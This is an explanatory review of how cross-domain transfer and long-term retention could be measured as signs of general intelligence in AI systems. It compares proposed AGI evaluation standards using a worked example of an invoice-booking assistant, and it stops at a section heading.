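# Measuring cross-domain transfer and long-term retention as indicators of general intelligence in AI systems

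## What transfer, retention and general intelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can handle a wide range of problems, including ones its makers did not prepare it for. There is no agreed test for it. Several researchers have proposed looking at how a system learns, particularly at transfer and retention. Transfer is the effect of learning in one domain on performance or learning in another. Retention is how much of what a system has learned it can still use after a delay or after learning other things.

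Suppose a company teaches its AI assistant in March how to book customer payments. The assistant must apply each payment to the customer's oldest unpaid invoice, apply anything left over to the next oldest, and skip invoices in dispute. In June a clerk enters a €900 payment from a customer with three open invoices. From oldest to newest, they are for €500, €300 and €400, and the €300 one is in dispute. The assistant should apply €500 to the first invoice and €400 to the last. If it does this because of what it learned in March, it has retained the rule.

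Then the warehouse staff send a problem. They have an order for 900 units, several batches of different ages, one batch on hold for a quality check, and a few past orders that show how they want orders filled. Nobody has written down the rule, but it is the same as before, with batches in place of invoices. An assistant that makes the connection should need fewer examples to learn it. That would be positive transfer from accounting, the source domain, to stock control, the target domain.

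Transfer can also be zero or negative. Suppose the warehouse holds food and ships whatever expires soonest, which is not always what arrived first. An assistant that carries over the "oldest first" rule from invoices will do worse than one with no experience of invoices.

Near transfer is transfer to a domain similar to the source, and far transfer is transfer to a dissimilar one. Booking payments to suppliers would be near transfer. Stock control is further from the source, though how far depends on whether one compares the vocabulary, which hardly overlaps, or the steps, which are identical. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) describes a classic finding from psychology that physics novices sort problems by surface features, such as the presence of an inclined plane, while experts sort them by principle, such as conservation of energy. Far transfer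 needs something like the experts' way of sorting.

The benefit can be delayed, and it can extend to earlier tasks as well as later ones. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) counts it as positive transfer even if learning one task only makes another easier to learn, as learning the piano does for the violin. The paper calls the effect on future tasks forward transfer and the effect on tasks already learned backward transfer. If the warehouse problem made the assistant better at booking payments, that would be backward transfer, which has proved hard to achieve in neural networks.

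### Breadth, transfer, memory and improvement

A correct answer to the warehouse question does not establish transfer, because a large language model was probably trained on several textbooks about stock rotation. It may be good at both accounting and stock control because its training covered both, without either helping the other, which would be breadth rather than transfer. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineering association, reports a recurring argument that current systems owe their range to enormous training corpora and lack the reasoning needed for truly novel problems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, which describes puzzle benchmarks for general intelligence, says that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data.

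An evaluator can tell breadth from transfer by giving the warehouse problem to a second copy of the assistant that never saw the accounting rules. If both copies do equally well, the transfer is zero, however good the answers are.

Memory for facts is a separate matter. In June the assistant might recite the payment rule word for word and still book €300 to the disputed invoice. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) criticises many existing benchmarks for testing only whether a system can recall information. It divides retention into four steps, each of which can fail: the information must survive, the system must find it and then use it, and using it must improve the result.

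If the assistant fails to apply the rule in June, it may have forgotten the rule or never learned it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, separates failures of learning from failures of memory. Telling which one occurred requires a test in March as well, because the June failure is a failure of memory only if the assistant could apply the rule correctly in March.

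Continual learning means learning from a sequence of experiences while keeping what is still useful from earlier ones. For example, the clerks correct the assistant's bookings over April and May, and by June it makes fewer mistakes, including on kinds of payment that no one ever corrected. Continual learning requires memory, and it also requires transfer when the experiences differ. But even excellent memory doesn't guarantee improvement, because a system can store every correction and still repeat the same error the following week.

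### Where a system can keep what it learns

A current AI system can store the March lesson in three places, which differ in the resources they require and in how long the lesson lasts. The table draws mainly on the comparison in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026).

| Place | How the lesson gets there | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
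| Weights: the numbers inside a neural network that training sets | Further training changes the numbers | Until later training disturbs it | Expensive to write, hard to correct or delete |
| Context: the text and other input a model can read while producing an answer | Someone puts the rulebook in front of the model | Until the session ends or the text no longer fits | Limited length, and models use long inputs unevenly |
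| External memory: notes, files or databases outside the weights and the context | The system saves a note | Until something deletes or overwrites it | Useless unless the system finds the note again |

Developers usually leave a model's weights unchanged once it is in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the standard order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job does not change its weights. The context is also empty at the start of each session, so the model that the clerk consults in June has the same weights as the one that read the rulebook in March but retains nothing from that session. The developer Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, wrote of its own long-running agents that "each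 new session begins with no memory of what came before."

Something has to carry the lesson over. The company can paste the rulebook in again. The harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, can save a note in March and retrieve it in June without the clerk noticing. Or someone can train the model's weights on the rules. Any of these could produce the same correct booking. Extra computation at the moment of answering does not count, because, as Hou and colleagues observe, searching longer or sampling more answers may improve one reply but usually leaves the system unchanged.

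Xu and colleagues think it matters whether a system stores a lesson in external memory or in its weights. They compare external memory to a diary, which helps only if a person consults it in a situation similar enough to bring the entry to mind. The system can use a lesson stored in its weights without looking anything up. Xu and colleagues also give conditions under which external memory becomes an inefficient way to learn.

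Their argument concerns combinations. Say a company has *k* = 20 rules and each job requires combining two of them, which makes *k*(*k* − 1)/2 = 190 possible pairs. The external memory holds *n* worked pairs, and the model always gets those right. On the remaining pairs it does the best it can from the examples it retrieves, and is right at most a fraction *a* of the time. Overall accuracy is then at most

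*n*/190 + (1 − *n*/190) × *a*.

With *a* = 0.6 and a target of 0.9, the memory must hold at least 143 pairs, three quarters of the total. This number grows with the square of the number of rules. A learner that changes its weights may need far fewer examples if the way the rules combine is simple enough to learn.

The argument depends on *a*. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement disappears if the model can infer from a few examples in its context how the rules combine, and reaches 90 percent on pairs it has never seen. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the argument on a frontier model with equal computing power on both sides. For a capable model and ordinary business rules, the diary may be good enough.

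External memory can greatly improve an agent (a model that acts through tools) even when the model's weights are frozen. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), such an agent stored verdicts and corrections from earlier tasks in an external memory. Running on Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a baseline with static document retrieval, and it solved 22 of 84 tasks that had previously gone unsolved. Because the system improved through experience while the model inside it stayed the same, anyone reporting such a result has to say whether they mean the system or the model.

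### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

Suppose the company does train the weights on its payment rules in March, then trains them on tax forms in April. By June the assistant is good at tax forms but has begun paying disputed invoices, which the payment rules forbid. This is interference, the loss of earlier learning caused by later learning. Abrupt interference in a neural network is called catastrophic forgetting.

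This happens because both lessons use the same weights. Training on tax forms moves each weight towards a value that suits tax forms, and so probably away from the value that suited payments. As van de Ven and colleagues recount, McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found drastic forgetting in simple networks after only a little training on new material. This contradicted a 1986 guess by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on the old task. A network that forgets the first of two tasks when it learns them in turn can master both if the training mixes them, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting.

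Large language models have this problem too. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as developers fine-tuned models on a succession of instructions. Among models with one to seven billion weights, the larger ones declined more. They also cite work in which part of the apparent loss was recoverable because the model still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it to the task. This still counts as a loss under the definition of retention used here, since the model cannot use the knowledge, but it is much easier to fix.

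External memory avoids this kind of overwriting, but a system that uses it can still forget. As notes pile up, an old one, such as the note about disputed invoices, can rank so low in the search results that the system never reads it, even though it is still stored intact. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting.

A file or a frozen set of weights does not change just because time passes. If an AI system does worse after three months, the cause is something that happened in that time, such as further training, new notes, or a change to the harness or the rules. A test that waits three months while nothing changes will therefore reveal very little.

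A learner has to balance plasticity, which is how well it learns new things, with stability, which is how well it retains old ones while doing so. Methods that reduce forgetting often make the network harder to change, so it learns less. Earlier learning can also gradually reduce a network's plasticity. Plasticity depends partly on how developers initially trained the model. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, found that the model with the best score at the end of initial training did not necessarily do best after further training.

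A stable learner can still change its behavior. If the company decides in July that disputed invoices should be paid after all, an assistant that keeps skipping them is rigid, and a retention test should not mark it correct. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes stability from rigidity in this way, and calls for learners that can revise and relearn as well as retain.

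Perfect retention is easy to achieve without any transfer, which is a good reason to measure the two together. Van de Ven and colleagues note that there is no forgetting if each task has its own separate network. But there is also no transfer, because the accounting network and the warehouse network share nothing.

### Why these might be signs of general intelligence

Developers cannot foresee everything people will ask of a system. For example, a company's payment rules may be private, and next year's rules do not exist yet. A system that transfers can make some progress on a problem it was not trained on, and if it also retains what it worked out, it can use that on the next problem. Over time, it can learn to do things its developers never taught it. This is close to an early meaning of AGI. Burnell and colleagues trace one origin of the term to a 2001 book project, which defined it partly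 as learning to solve problems unknown to the system when it was created.

One objection is that breadth may be enough. If training already covers nearly everything people want a system to do, it hardly matters whether the system could have learned the rest. The strength of this objection depends on how much of the work is like the example of the company's private rules, and on which of at least three rival definitions of general intelligence one accepts.

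Some researchers define general intelligence as breadth of ability. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) ask whether a system matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from correlations among test scores, with a general factor above broad and narrow abilities. Each of ten abilities counts for 10 percent of the total score. One is storing new information in long-term memory, on which GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) both scored zero, though their totals were 27 and 57 percent. Those zeros are a poor guide to later systems. Transfer is not scored separately. A system could in principle score 90 percent while retaining nothing it learned after training, although Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a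 score of 100 percent.

ARC Prize follows the researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the system already knew, how much experience it had and how hard the generalisation was. Under this definition, transfer is almost the same thing as intelligence. An assistant that works out the warehouse's rule from two examples is more efficient than one that needs ten, though a fair comparison has to count the accounting lesson as part of its experience. Retention matters less directly, in that a system that forgets a skill needs more experience to relearn it. The weak point is the choice of tasks, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests built on this definition may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

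Psychologists have long used "general intelligence" to mean a single factor that underlies performance on many mental tests. Charles Spearman proposed this factor, *g*, in 1904 after noticing that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such a factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores, compared with the 40 to 60 percent typical of people. On a set of four benchmarks, the share was 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and 64 percent for those released from September 2024 on. The later group contained only four models, so the decline is only suggestive.

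A common factor of this kind is a property of a population of models. It could arise because learning in one domain helps in others. It could equally arise because the models all trained on much the same text or because newer models are better at everything, two possibilities that Krakauer raises. For anyone who holds this third view, a transfer experiment is a way to find out which explanation is right, because it changes what a single system has learned in one domain and measures the effect in another.

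## Choosing among the proposed standards for a general system

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Researchers have proposed several standards that would supply at least some of these, but they treat learning and memory so differently that a system could do well by one and badly by another.

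### Measuring the learning itself

Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016) argue in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that a general system needs more than an ordinary exam, which measures what the system can do at the time of the test. Such a system must cope with tasks its designers did not foresee, so it has to change as it learns, and a single exam cannot detect change. Bieger and colleagues want evaluators to measure learning rate, retention, transfer and sensitivity to interference directly.

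*P*(*X*, *A*, *K*) denotes the performance of system *A* on task *X* when it has knowledge *K*. Separating *A* from *K* lets an evaluator hold the system fixed and vary what it has learned. To measure transfer from *X* to *Y*, the evaluator compares the system's performance on *Y* after training only on *Y* with its performance after training on *X* and then *Y*.

Suppose the assistant needs ten hours of training on warehouse orders to reach 90 percent accuracy, and a copy that has already spent five hours on accounting needs only six. The accounting saved four hours of warehouse training, which Bieger and colleagues call training time transfer. The copy's total training time, called the composite time transfer, was 5 + 6 = 11 hours. That is an hour longer than training on warehouse orders alone, so a teacher who cared only about warehouse work would save time by skipping the accounting,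 even though it helped.

An evaluator can also give both copies the same number of hours and compare their final accuracy, or compare how much new knowledge each had to acquire. The evaluator can measure interference with the same kind of comparison by retesting accounting after the warehouse training.

Bieger and colleagues also want tests of understanding, since a system can perform well on a task it understands poorly. Their example is image recognisers that rivalled people but were fooled by nonsense images. To show that it understands something, a system should be able to predict it, achieve goals that involve it, explain it and recreate it. For the payment rule, that might mean predicting which invoice a payment will settle, explaining why the payment skipped another invoice, and writing the rule out for a new clerk.

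They offer no test and consider it futile to look for a single one, or even a standard battery, because systems and the purposes of testing them differ too much. They call for a theory of tasks that would let evaluators build tests of known size, difficulty and distance from one another, but admit that no one has developed it yet. Until someone does, an evaluator who follows them knows what to measure but has to choose the tasks, the delay and the pass mark.

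François Chollet's definition of intelligence, as efficiency in acquiring skills, comes from a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which expresses it as a formula. Leaving out some weighting terms, a system's score on a task it has learned is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

and its intelligence is the average over a range of tasks. If two assistants both learn the warehouse's rule, and one of them got by on half as much prior knowledge and experience in total, it scores twice as high. Chollet defines these quantities in terms of the shortest possible computer programs, whose length nobody can calculate in general. Any real benchmark therefore has to use substitutes.

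ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from Chollet's ARC Prize, counts an agent's actions as a substitute for measuring its experience directly. The agent enters an unfamiliar environment with no written instructions and has to work out the goal and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the number of actions shows how much experience of the environment the agent needed, which a record of success alone would miss.

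Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. According to AGI Society, Astra then scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with an adapter that keeps its reasoning between requests. Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline. The gap between its two scores suggests that even this test depends heavily on a kind of short-term retention, although it doesn't score retention.

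The count covers only experience inside the environment. Chollet's formula also divides by prior knowledge, which for a large language model is enormous and hard to measure. A low count could mean that a model learns fast or that it trained on similar games, so an evaluator cannot determine from the count alone how much transfer contributed to the score.

### Scorecards of human abilities

A different approach is to list the abilities that people have and check a system against the list. Hendrycks and colleagues list ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. Retention falls under long-term memory storage, and an appendix to their paper describes the tests for that ability in some detail.

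| Kind of memory | Points | What the system must do later |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | 4 | Match names with faces, voices or life details (2); follow a user's preferences without a reminder (1); carry out a procedure it has learned (1) |
| Meaningful | 3 | Give the gist of a 3,000-word story (1) and of a film (1); recall past conversations and their order (1) |
| Verbatim | 3 | Reproduce a phone number, limerick or short proof (1), a set of words or images (1), and a diagram or layout (1) |

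All the tests take place in a new session, with external tools such as internet search turned off. The new session stops a model from passing by holding everything in a long context, a workaround that Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion." In most tests the questions come after "48 hours' worth of experiences," but for user preferences and one of the procedures they come after a week's worth.

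Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to remember what it learned after two days' or a week's worth of other activity. The activity matters because a delay in which a frozen model sits idle tests almost nothing. But they do not say how many words or tasks make up 48 hours of experience for a machine that reads far faster than a person, so two evaluators could make very different choices and both claim to have followed the standard.

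Some of the tests are strict. In one, the system sees 10 to 20 words and must later name them with at least 90 percent precision and 90 percent recall. With 20 words, a system that names 18 of them and adds two that were not on the list barely passes. Other tests are close to ordinary work. In one, an evaluator teaches the system a three-step procedure for cleaning a certain type of dataset, then asks it to clean such a dataset after a week's worth of other experiences. The accounting assistant faced the same test in June, with a €900 payment in place of the dataset. In a test of revision, a user mentions now weighing 160 pounds rather than 155, and the system must later use the new figure to calculate body mass index.

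Nothing in the battery resembles the warehouse problem. The closest items are under on-the-spot reasoning, where four points are for working out the rule behind a pattern and one is for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. GPT-5 got two of the four pattern points and missed the card-sorting point. These items require a system to deal with something new, but they don't show whether anything it learned earlier helped, because every system takes them without a lesson beforehand.

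The total score can also rise a long way without any gain in retention. It rose 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none of those points came from storage. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) attribute the models' zero scores for storage to their frozen weights. They expected ordinary engineering to close every other gap, but thought storage would take a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja, who worked on the framework, gave a 50 percent chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80 percent by the end of 2030. This forecast is partly about retention, because the other nine abilities add up to 90 points and a system needs more than half of the storage points to pass 95.

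Nobody appears to have published a score for any 2026 model on this battery. Hendrycks and colleagues' website gives figures only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also covers Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two other models, but uses 17 different benchmarks for them. Anyone running a new test would have to decide whether memory built into the product counts as an external tool.

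The Google DeepMind framework also has ten headings, but it treats learning and memory as separate faculties. Burnell and colleagues list six kinds of learning, including learning by watching others, learning from rewards and punishments, and forming concepts. They judge memory by how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. They also count forgetting as an ability, since a system should be able to discard wrong or outdated information. An assistant would get credit for dropping the rule about disputed invoices when the company abolishes it.

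The separation helps an evaluator tell forgetting from a failure to learn. Hendrycks and colleagues test storage only after the delay, so a score of zero could result from either.

Burnell and colleagues have no heading for transfer. The closest headings are concept formation, which they call important for generalisation, and analogical reasoning, which means using the similarities between two situations to draw conclusions about one of them. Both would help a system apply the accounting lesson in the warehouse. But analogy tests usually present the two situations together, so a system might do well on them and still fail to notice, months after the accounting lesson, that the lesson applies to a pallet of stock.

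Burnell and colleagues propose a testing procedure but provide no finished tests and do not specify how long to wait before testing retention. They say evaluators should use private tasks that the system cannot have seen, have a third party audit the tasks, vary the format, and report where the system falls among a sample of people who did the same tasks. The three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. They also find large gaps in existing benchmarks for several areas, including learning, so anyone who adopts this standard will have to build some of the most relevant tests.

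### Persistence as part of the definition

Both scorecards cover retention under just one of the ten headings. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) gives persistence a larger role. A model might score 70 percent on reasoning today and 30 percent on similar problems in a new session tomorrow. A scorecard based on a single test would record the 70 percent, which Reynolds thinks measures something temporary.

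For a frozen model, a new session tomorrow is the same as a new session today, so a fall like this would normally mean that the first score depended on material in the context, which is the kind of case Reynolds means. The wait therefore matters less than what the evaluator removes between the two tests.

The argument behind this uses an idea from the philosophy of science, the homeostatic property cluster, which is a set of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Biological species are the standard example. Their members share many traits because they interbreed and have common ancestors, though the boundaries between species are fuzzy and there are exceptions. Reynolds thinks intelligence is similar, in that brain development, memory consolidation and deliberate self-control keep a person's reasoning, memory and perception together. When stress reduces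 working memory, for example, a person can compensate by relying more on long-term knowledge.

An evaluator therefore has to test both the abilities and whatever maintains them. A system that has all the right abilities when tested, but no means of keeping them when conditions change, has in Reynolds's words "a capability profile, not general intelligence." On this view, persistence is part of what general intelligence is, which is a stronger claim than that memory is useful.

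Reynolds proposes three indices of stability. One is for how well taught material survives, and another is for whether a system makes fewer mistakes when it has the chance to correct itself. The third, the profile stability index, measures whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when conditions change. The evaluator runs a ten-part battery once, then runs it again under several disturbances, such as a delay or the removal of some support. For each disturbance the evaluator calculates the correlation *r* between the original ten scores and the new ones. Correlations do not average well as they stand, so Reynolds converts each to *z* = arctanh(*r*), takes the mean, and converts it back to get an average correlation *r̄*. The index is

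(1 + *r̄*) / 2.

If two disturbances have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, their *z* values are 1.47 and 0.55. The mean *z* is 1.01, so *r̄* is 0.77 and the index is 0.88.

The index can mislead in two ways. If the new profile is uncorrelated with the old one, *r̄* is 0 and the index is 0.5, which looks like a middling result but means the pattern has been completely lost. Correlation also ignores the overall level of the scores, so a system whose ten scores all fell by half would still get a perfect 1. Reports that use the index should therefore include the raw scores next to it.

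Whether persistence belongs in the definition is disputed. Reynolds argues that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, while a system that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. But some people with brain injuries can no longer form lasting memories and still reason and converse well, and few would say that they have lost their general intelligence. Reynolds partly answers this objection by treating membership in the cluster as a matter of degree. Still, the argument seems to show that a system without retention will make little progress, not that its current reasoning isn't real. Despite this argument, Reynolds's own illustrative weights give storage only 7 percent of the total, less than Hendrycks and colleagues give it, because the weights are based mainly on data about people.

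### A scorecard with a line for transfer

*Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (Doleh and Chinnam, 2026) proposes nine dimensions for measuring how a system reaches its answers as well as whether they are right. One of these, knowledge transfer, covers accuracy in new domains with few or no examples, the quality of the system's analogies, its use of abstract concepts, and how steeply its performance falls as the new domain becomes less like the old one.

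Some of these measures do not isolate transfer. High accuracy in a new domain can come from broad training instead. A steep fall in accuracy across domains could mean that the model transfers poorly, or only that its training included less text about the more distant domains. Doleh and Chinnam hope to rule out memorisation by generating new scenarios, but a model can still draw on general knowledge of the field. An evaluator therefore still needs the comparison that Bieger and colleagues describe.

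Retention falls under a dimension called memory integration, which covers whether a system stays consistent, keeps track of earlier information and updates it correctly over the turns of a conversation. A model can do all of this within its context, so it could score very well and still remember none of the conversation the next day.

Doleh and Chinnam also predict numerically how scores will correlate, which no other proposal here does. They expect scores for memory integration and knowledge transfer to correlate at more than 0.5, because a system has to store and retrieve knowledge before it can apply it in a new domain. A correlation above 0.85 would count against them, as it would suggest that the two dimensions measure the same thing. When a system is very uncertain, they expect transfer to correlate negatively with the control of hallucinations, at below −0.3, because a system that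 readily applies ideas in new domains will also be more likely to make things up. The assistant that insists on "oldest first" in a food warehouse makes roughly this kind of mistake.

These predictions are untested. Doleh and Chinnam suggest extending a future study to ten or more models, but ten would probably be too few. If ten models gave a correlation of exactly 0.5, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.19 to 0.86, so the two abilities could still be unrelated or the same. Excluding zero at that correlation would take 16 models, and more if several came from one developer and resembled each other. Even a firm correlation could arise because newer models are better at everything, the problem Krakauer raises for the general factor.

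There are other reasons to treat this standard as a plan. Doleh and Chinnam give profiles only for two invented models. They intend to use language models as judges, but acknowledge that these may agree less about cognitive qualities than about simpler features. They reject a single overall score and a general factor, but concede that real data may contain such a factor.

### Comparing the standards

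The table compares the six proposals. ARC-AGI-3 stands in for Chollet's definition, since it is the form in which one can actually apply it.

| Standard | Scores transfer? | Scores retention? | Delay | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bieger and colleagues | Yes, as the effect of earlier training | Yes | Left to the evaluator | None set |
| ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize | Not separately | No | None | Number of actions people need |
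| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Yes, 10 points of 100 | 48 hours' or a week's worth of experiences | Well-educated adults |
| Burnell and colleagues | No | Yes, as memory, apart from learning | None set | Representative adults with at least upper secondary education |
| Reynolds | No | Yes, as storage and as durable learning | Across sessions, with examples of 24 and 72 hours | Those of the battery it extends |
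| Doleh and Chinnam | Yes, mostly as performance in new domains | Only within a conversation | Turns of a conversation | None |

Five of the six proposed standards include retention as a separate item, or four if retention within a single conversation does not count. Only two include transfer separately, and they are the least ready to use. Bieger and colleagues define transfer properly but provide no tasks, and Doleh and Chinnam have not yet tried their measures on a real system. None of the six offers a finished test of both transfer and retention over days.

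These scorecards probably leave out transfer because most of them borrow from tests of people. A psychologist can test a person's memory by asking again later, but measuring transfer takes an experiment that compares a group given an earlier lesson with a group that wasn't. It therefore doesn't fit on a list of abilities that can be tested in one person. Much of this difficulty goes away with AI systems. An evaluator with access to a system can often copy it, teach only one of the copies, and compare the two, which were identical until the lesson. This comparison is far cleaner than one between two groups of people, so evaluators have little excuse for leaving transfer out.

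The best standard depends on the question. For comparing a system with an educated adult, the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues is the most practical because it has the most concrete storage tests and published scores for real models. An evaluator should report the storage score separately and state how much activity stood in for 48 hours. ARC-AGI-3 suits questions about how quickly a system learns in an unfamiliar setting, but one system has already scored 99.9 percent in one configuration, so the test may soon stop distinguishing the best systems. The procedure of Burnell and colleagues is worth following for any new test, especially its use of private tasks and an outside audit.

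Whichever standard an evaluator picks, the transfer experiment will probably have to come from outside it. This need not add much work, because one lesson can test both transfer and retention. Suppose an evaluator teaches the payment rule to one copy of the assistant and not to another. The taught copy gets 90 percent of payments right immediately and 81 percent after a week's worth of other work, so it has kept nine tenths of its accuracy. Both copies then try the warehouse problem, which the lesson did not cover, and the taught copy scores 70 percent, eight points higher than the other. The battery of Hendrycks and colleagues would have counted only the 81 percent.

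A claim that a system has reached general intelligence also needs a threshold, and only Hendrycks and colleagues set one, at 100. Burnell and colleagues describe what it would mean to beat half of the human sample, or 99 percent of it, on all ten faculties, but do not call either result AGI. The other proposals set no threshold. An evaluator using them can say that one system transfers or retains more than another, but has no basis for claiming that either is AGI.

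## Deciding what counts as the system under test

Suppose the accounting assistant books the €900 payment correctly in June because it reads a note it saved in March. If someone deletes the note, it pays the disputed invoice. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so whether the assistant remembers the rule depends on whether the note counts as part of the assistant. An evaluator has to decide this before testing, and two of the scorecards in the previous section support opposite choices.

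### Whether a memory aid is part of the system

Hendrycks and colleagues distrust such aids and call two of them "capability contortions." The first is using a long context in place of memory, for example to hold an entire codebase. They object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and does not scale to work that builds on days or weeks of experience. The second is document search, in which a system looks up relevant text and adds it to the context before answering. They think search hides two weaknesses: the model cannot reliably recall facts that its weights already contain, and it has no store of private experience that it can keep updating.

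The objections to long contexts are partly about engineering, which has improved. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 96.3 percent on a test of retrieving hidden items from inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read), compared with 73.8 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding an item is easier than building on weeks of work, but a long context is a better substitute for memory than it was in 2025.

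Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights, such as a LoRA adapter. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original weights unchanged, and they can keep it in a separate file. So Hendrycks and colleagues accept add-on parts, but they seem to object to looking things up.

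Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including any tools or modules built into it. Testing the model alone is becoming impractical because developers often do not disclose how a product works inside, and its parts may not be separable. It is also becoming less informative because people use the complete product. For memory, Burnell and colleagues accept any mechanism a system uses.

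Burnell and colleagues admit that this has awkward results. A model seems to become more intelligent when it gets a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A system that can search the internet could answer questions about historical events without remembering any of them. They want evaluators to consider such cases test by test, and at least to give the human comparison group the same tools.

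Much of this disagreement goes away if the evaluator asks where the information came from. The assistant wrote its March note after a lesson, so if it uses the note in June, the system has retained what someone taught it. If a clerk pastes in the rulebook in June, or the assistant finds the rule on the internet, a correct booking shows only that it can follow a rule it has just read. Asking about the source separates memory from outside help, but it doesn't settle whether to credit the model or the harness for the note.

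The harness can also contain hidden outside help. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes tests with Duke University on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a known game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Reporting only the known game's score would have credited the model with strategies that people had worked out for it.

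### Taking the support away

Reynolds proposes an experiment to distinguish a support that extends an ability from one that replaces it. The evaluator runs the same tests under three conditions:

1. Full support, with all the usual tools, context and document search.
2. Degraded support. For example, the evaluator corrupts or removes 30 percent of the database, limits the context to 20 percent of its maximum length, or swaps in weaker tools.
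3. No support, which means a new session with minimal context, no document search and no external tools.

Reynolds calls a support compensatory if the score falls by less than 20 percentage points at each step as the support is degraded. The profile stability index, which measures whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses, should also stay above 0.7, and durable learning and self-correction should stay within 20 percent of their starting values. The signs of a contortion are a score loss of more than 30 points at the first step or a near-total collapse at the second, a profile stability index below 0.5, and almost no retention of taught material.

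Two imaginary systems that both score 80 percent on retrieval with full support illustrate the difference. The first keeps its facts in a long context, and its score falls to 45 percent with a shorter context and 20 percent with none. The second uses document search, and its score falls to 70 percent with a damaged database and 65 percent with none. Reynolds treats the first system's context as a contortion and the second system's search as a real extension of its abilities.

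Reynolds made up these scores to illustrate the idea, and the cut-offs need work before anyone relies on them. A loss of 25 points falls into neither category. A system that drops from 80 to 61 to 42 percent stays within the limit at each step, though it loses nearly half its score overall. On the profile index, a system whose original pattern has vanished completely scores exactly 0.5, which is just too high to count as a collapse.

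A more basic difficulty is that people also do worse without their notebooks. Reynolds answers that people can still function without their tools, only less efficiently. This is true of skills such as arithmetic, which an accountant can do slowly without a calculator, but not of arbitrary facts. An accountant who loses the ledger may have no idea which of a customer's 40 invoices are in dispute, and nobody would conclude from this that the accountant is unintelligent.

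A system designed to rely on external memory will fail this test because of that design. Suppose the assistant's notes are the only record of 100 private rules, and it applies the rules correctly 80 percent of the time. If the evaluator deletes 30 percent of the notes at random, the score should fall to about 0.7 × 80 = 56 percent. If the evaluator then deletes the rest, the score should fall almost to zero, which Reynolds would count as a contortion. The evaluator could have predicted both results from the design, and neither measures how well the assistant learns a new rule, finds the right note or applies it.

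The test also treats designs unequally. An assistant that learned the same 100 rules through changes to its weights would lose almost nothing, because the evaluator removes the database but leaves the weights unchanged.

The experiment is still worth running, because it shows where a system keeps what it has learned and how badly a product will fail if its database goes down. Missing and corrupted entries need separate runs, since removing a note tests whether the assistant can manage without it, while falsifying one tests whether the assistant notices the error. Reynolds would go further and base a system's score on the degraded or minimal condition, so a system that scores 90 percent with full support and 45 percent without it would be credited with only 45 percent. That is reasonable for a claim about the model alone, but too harsh for a product that always comes with its memory.

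### One model under two harnesses

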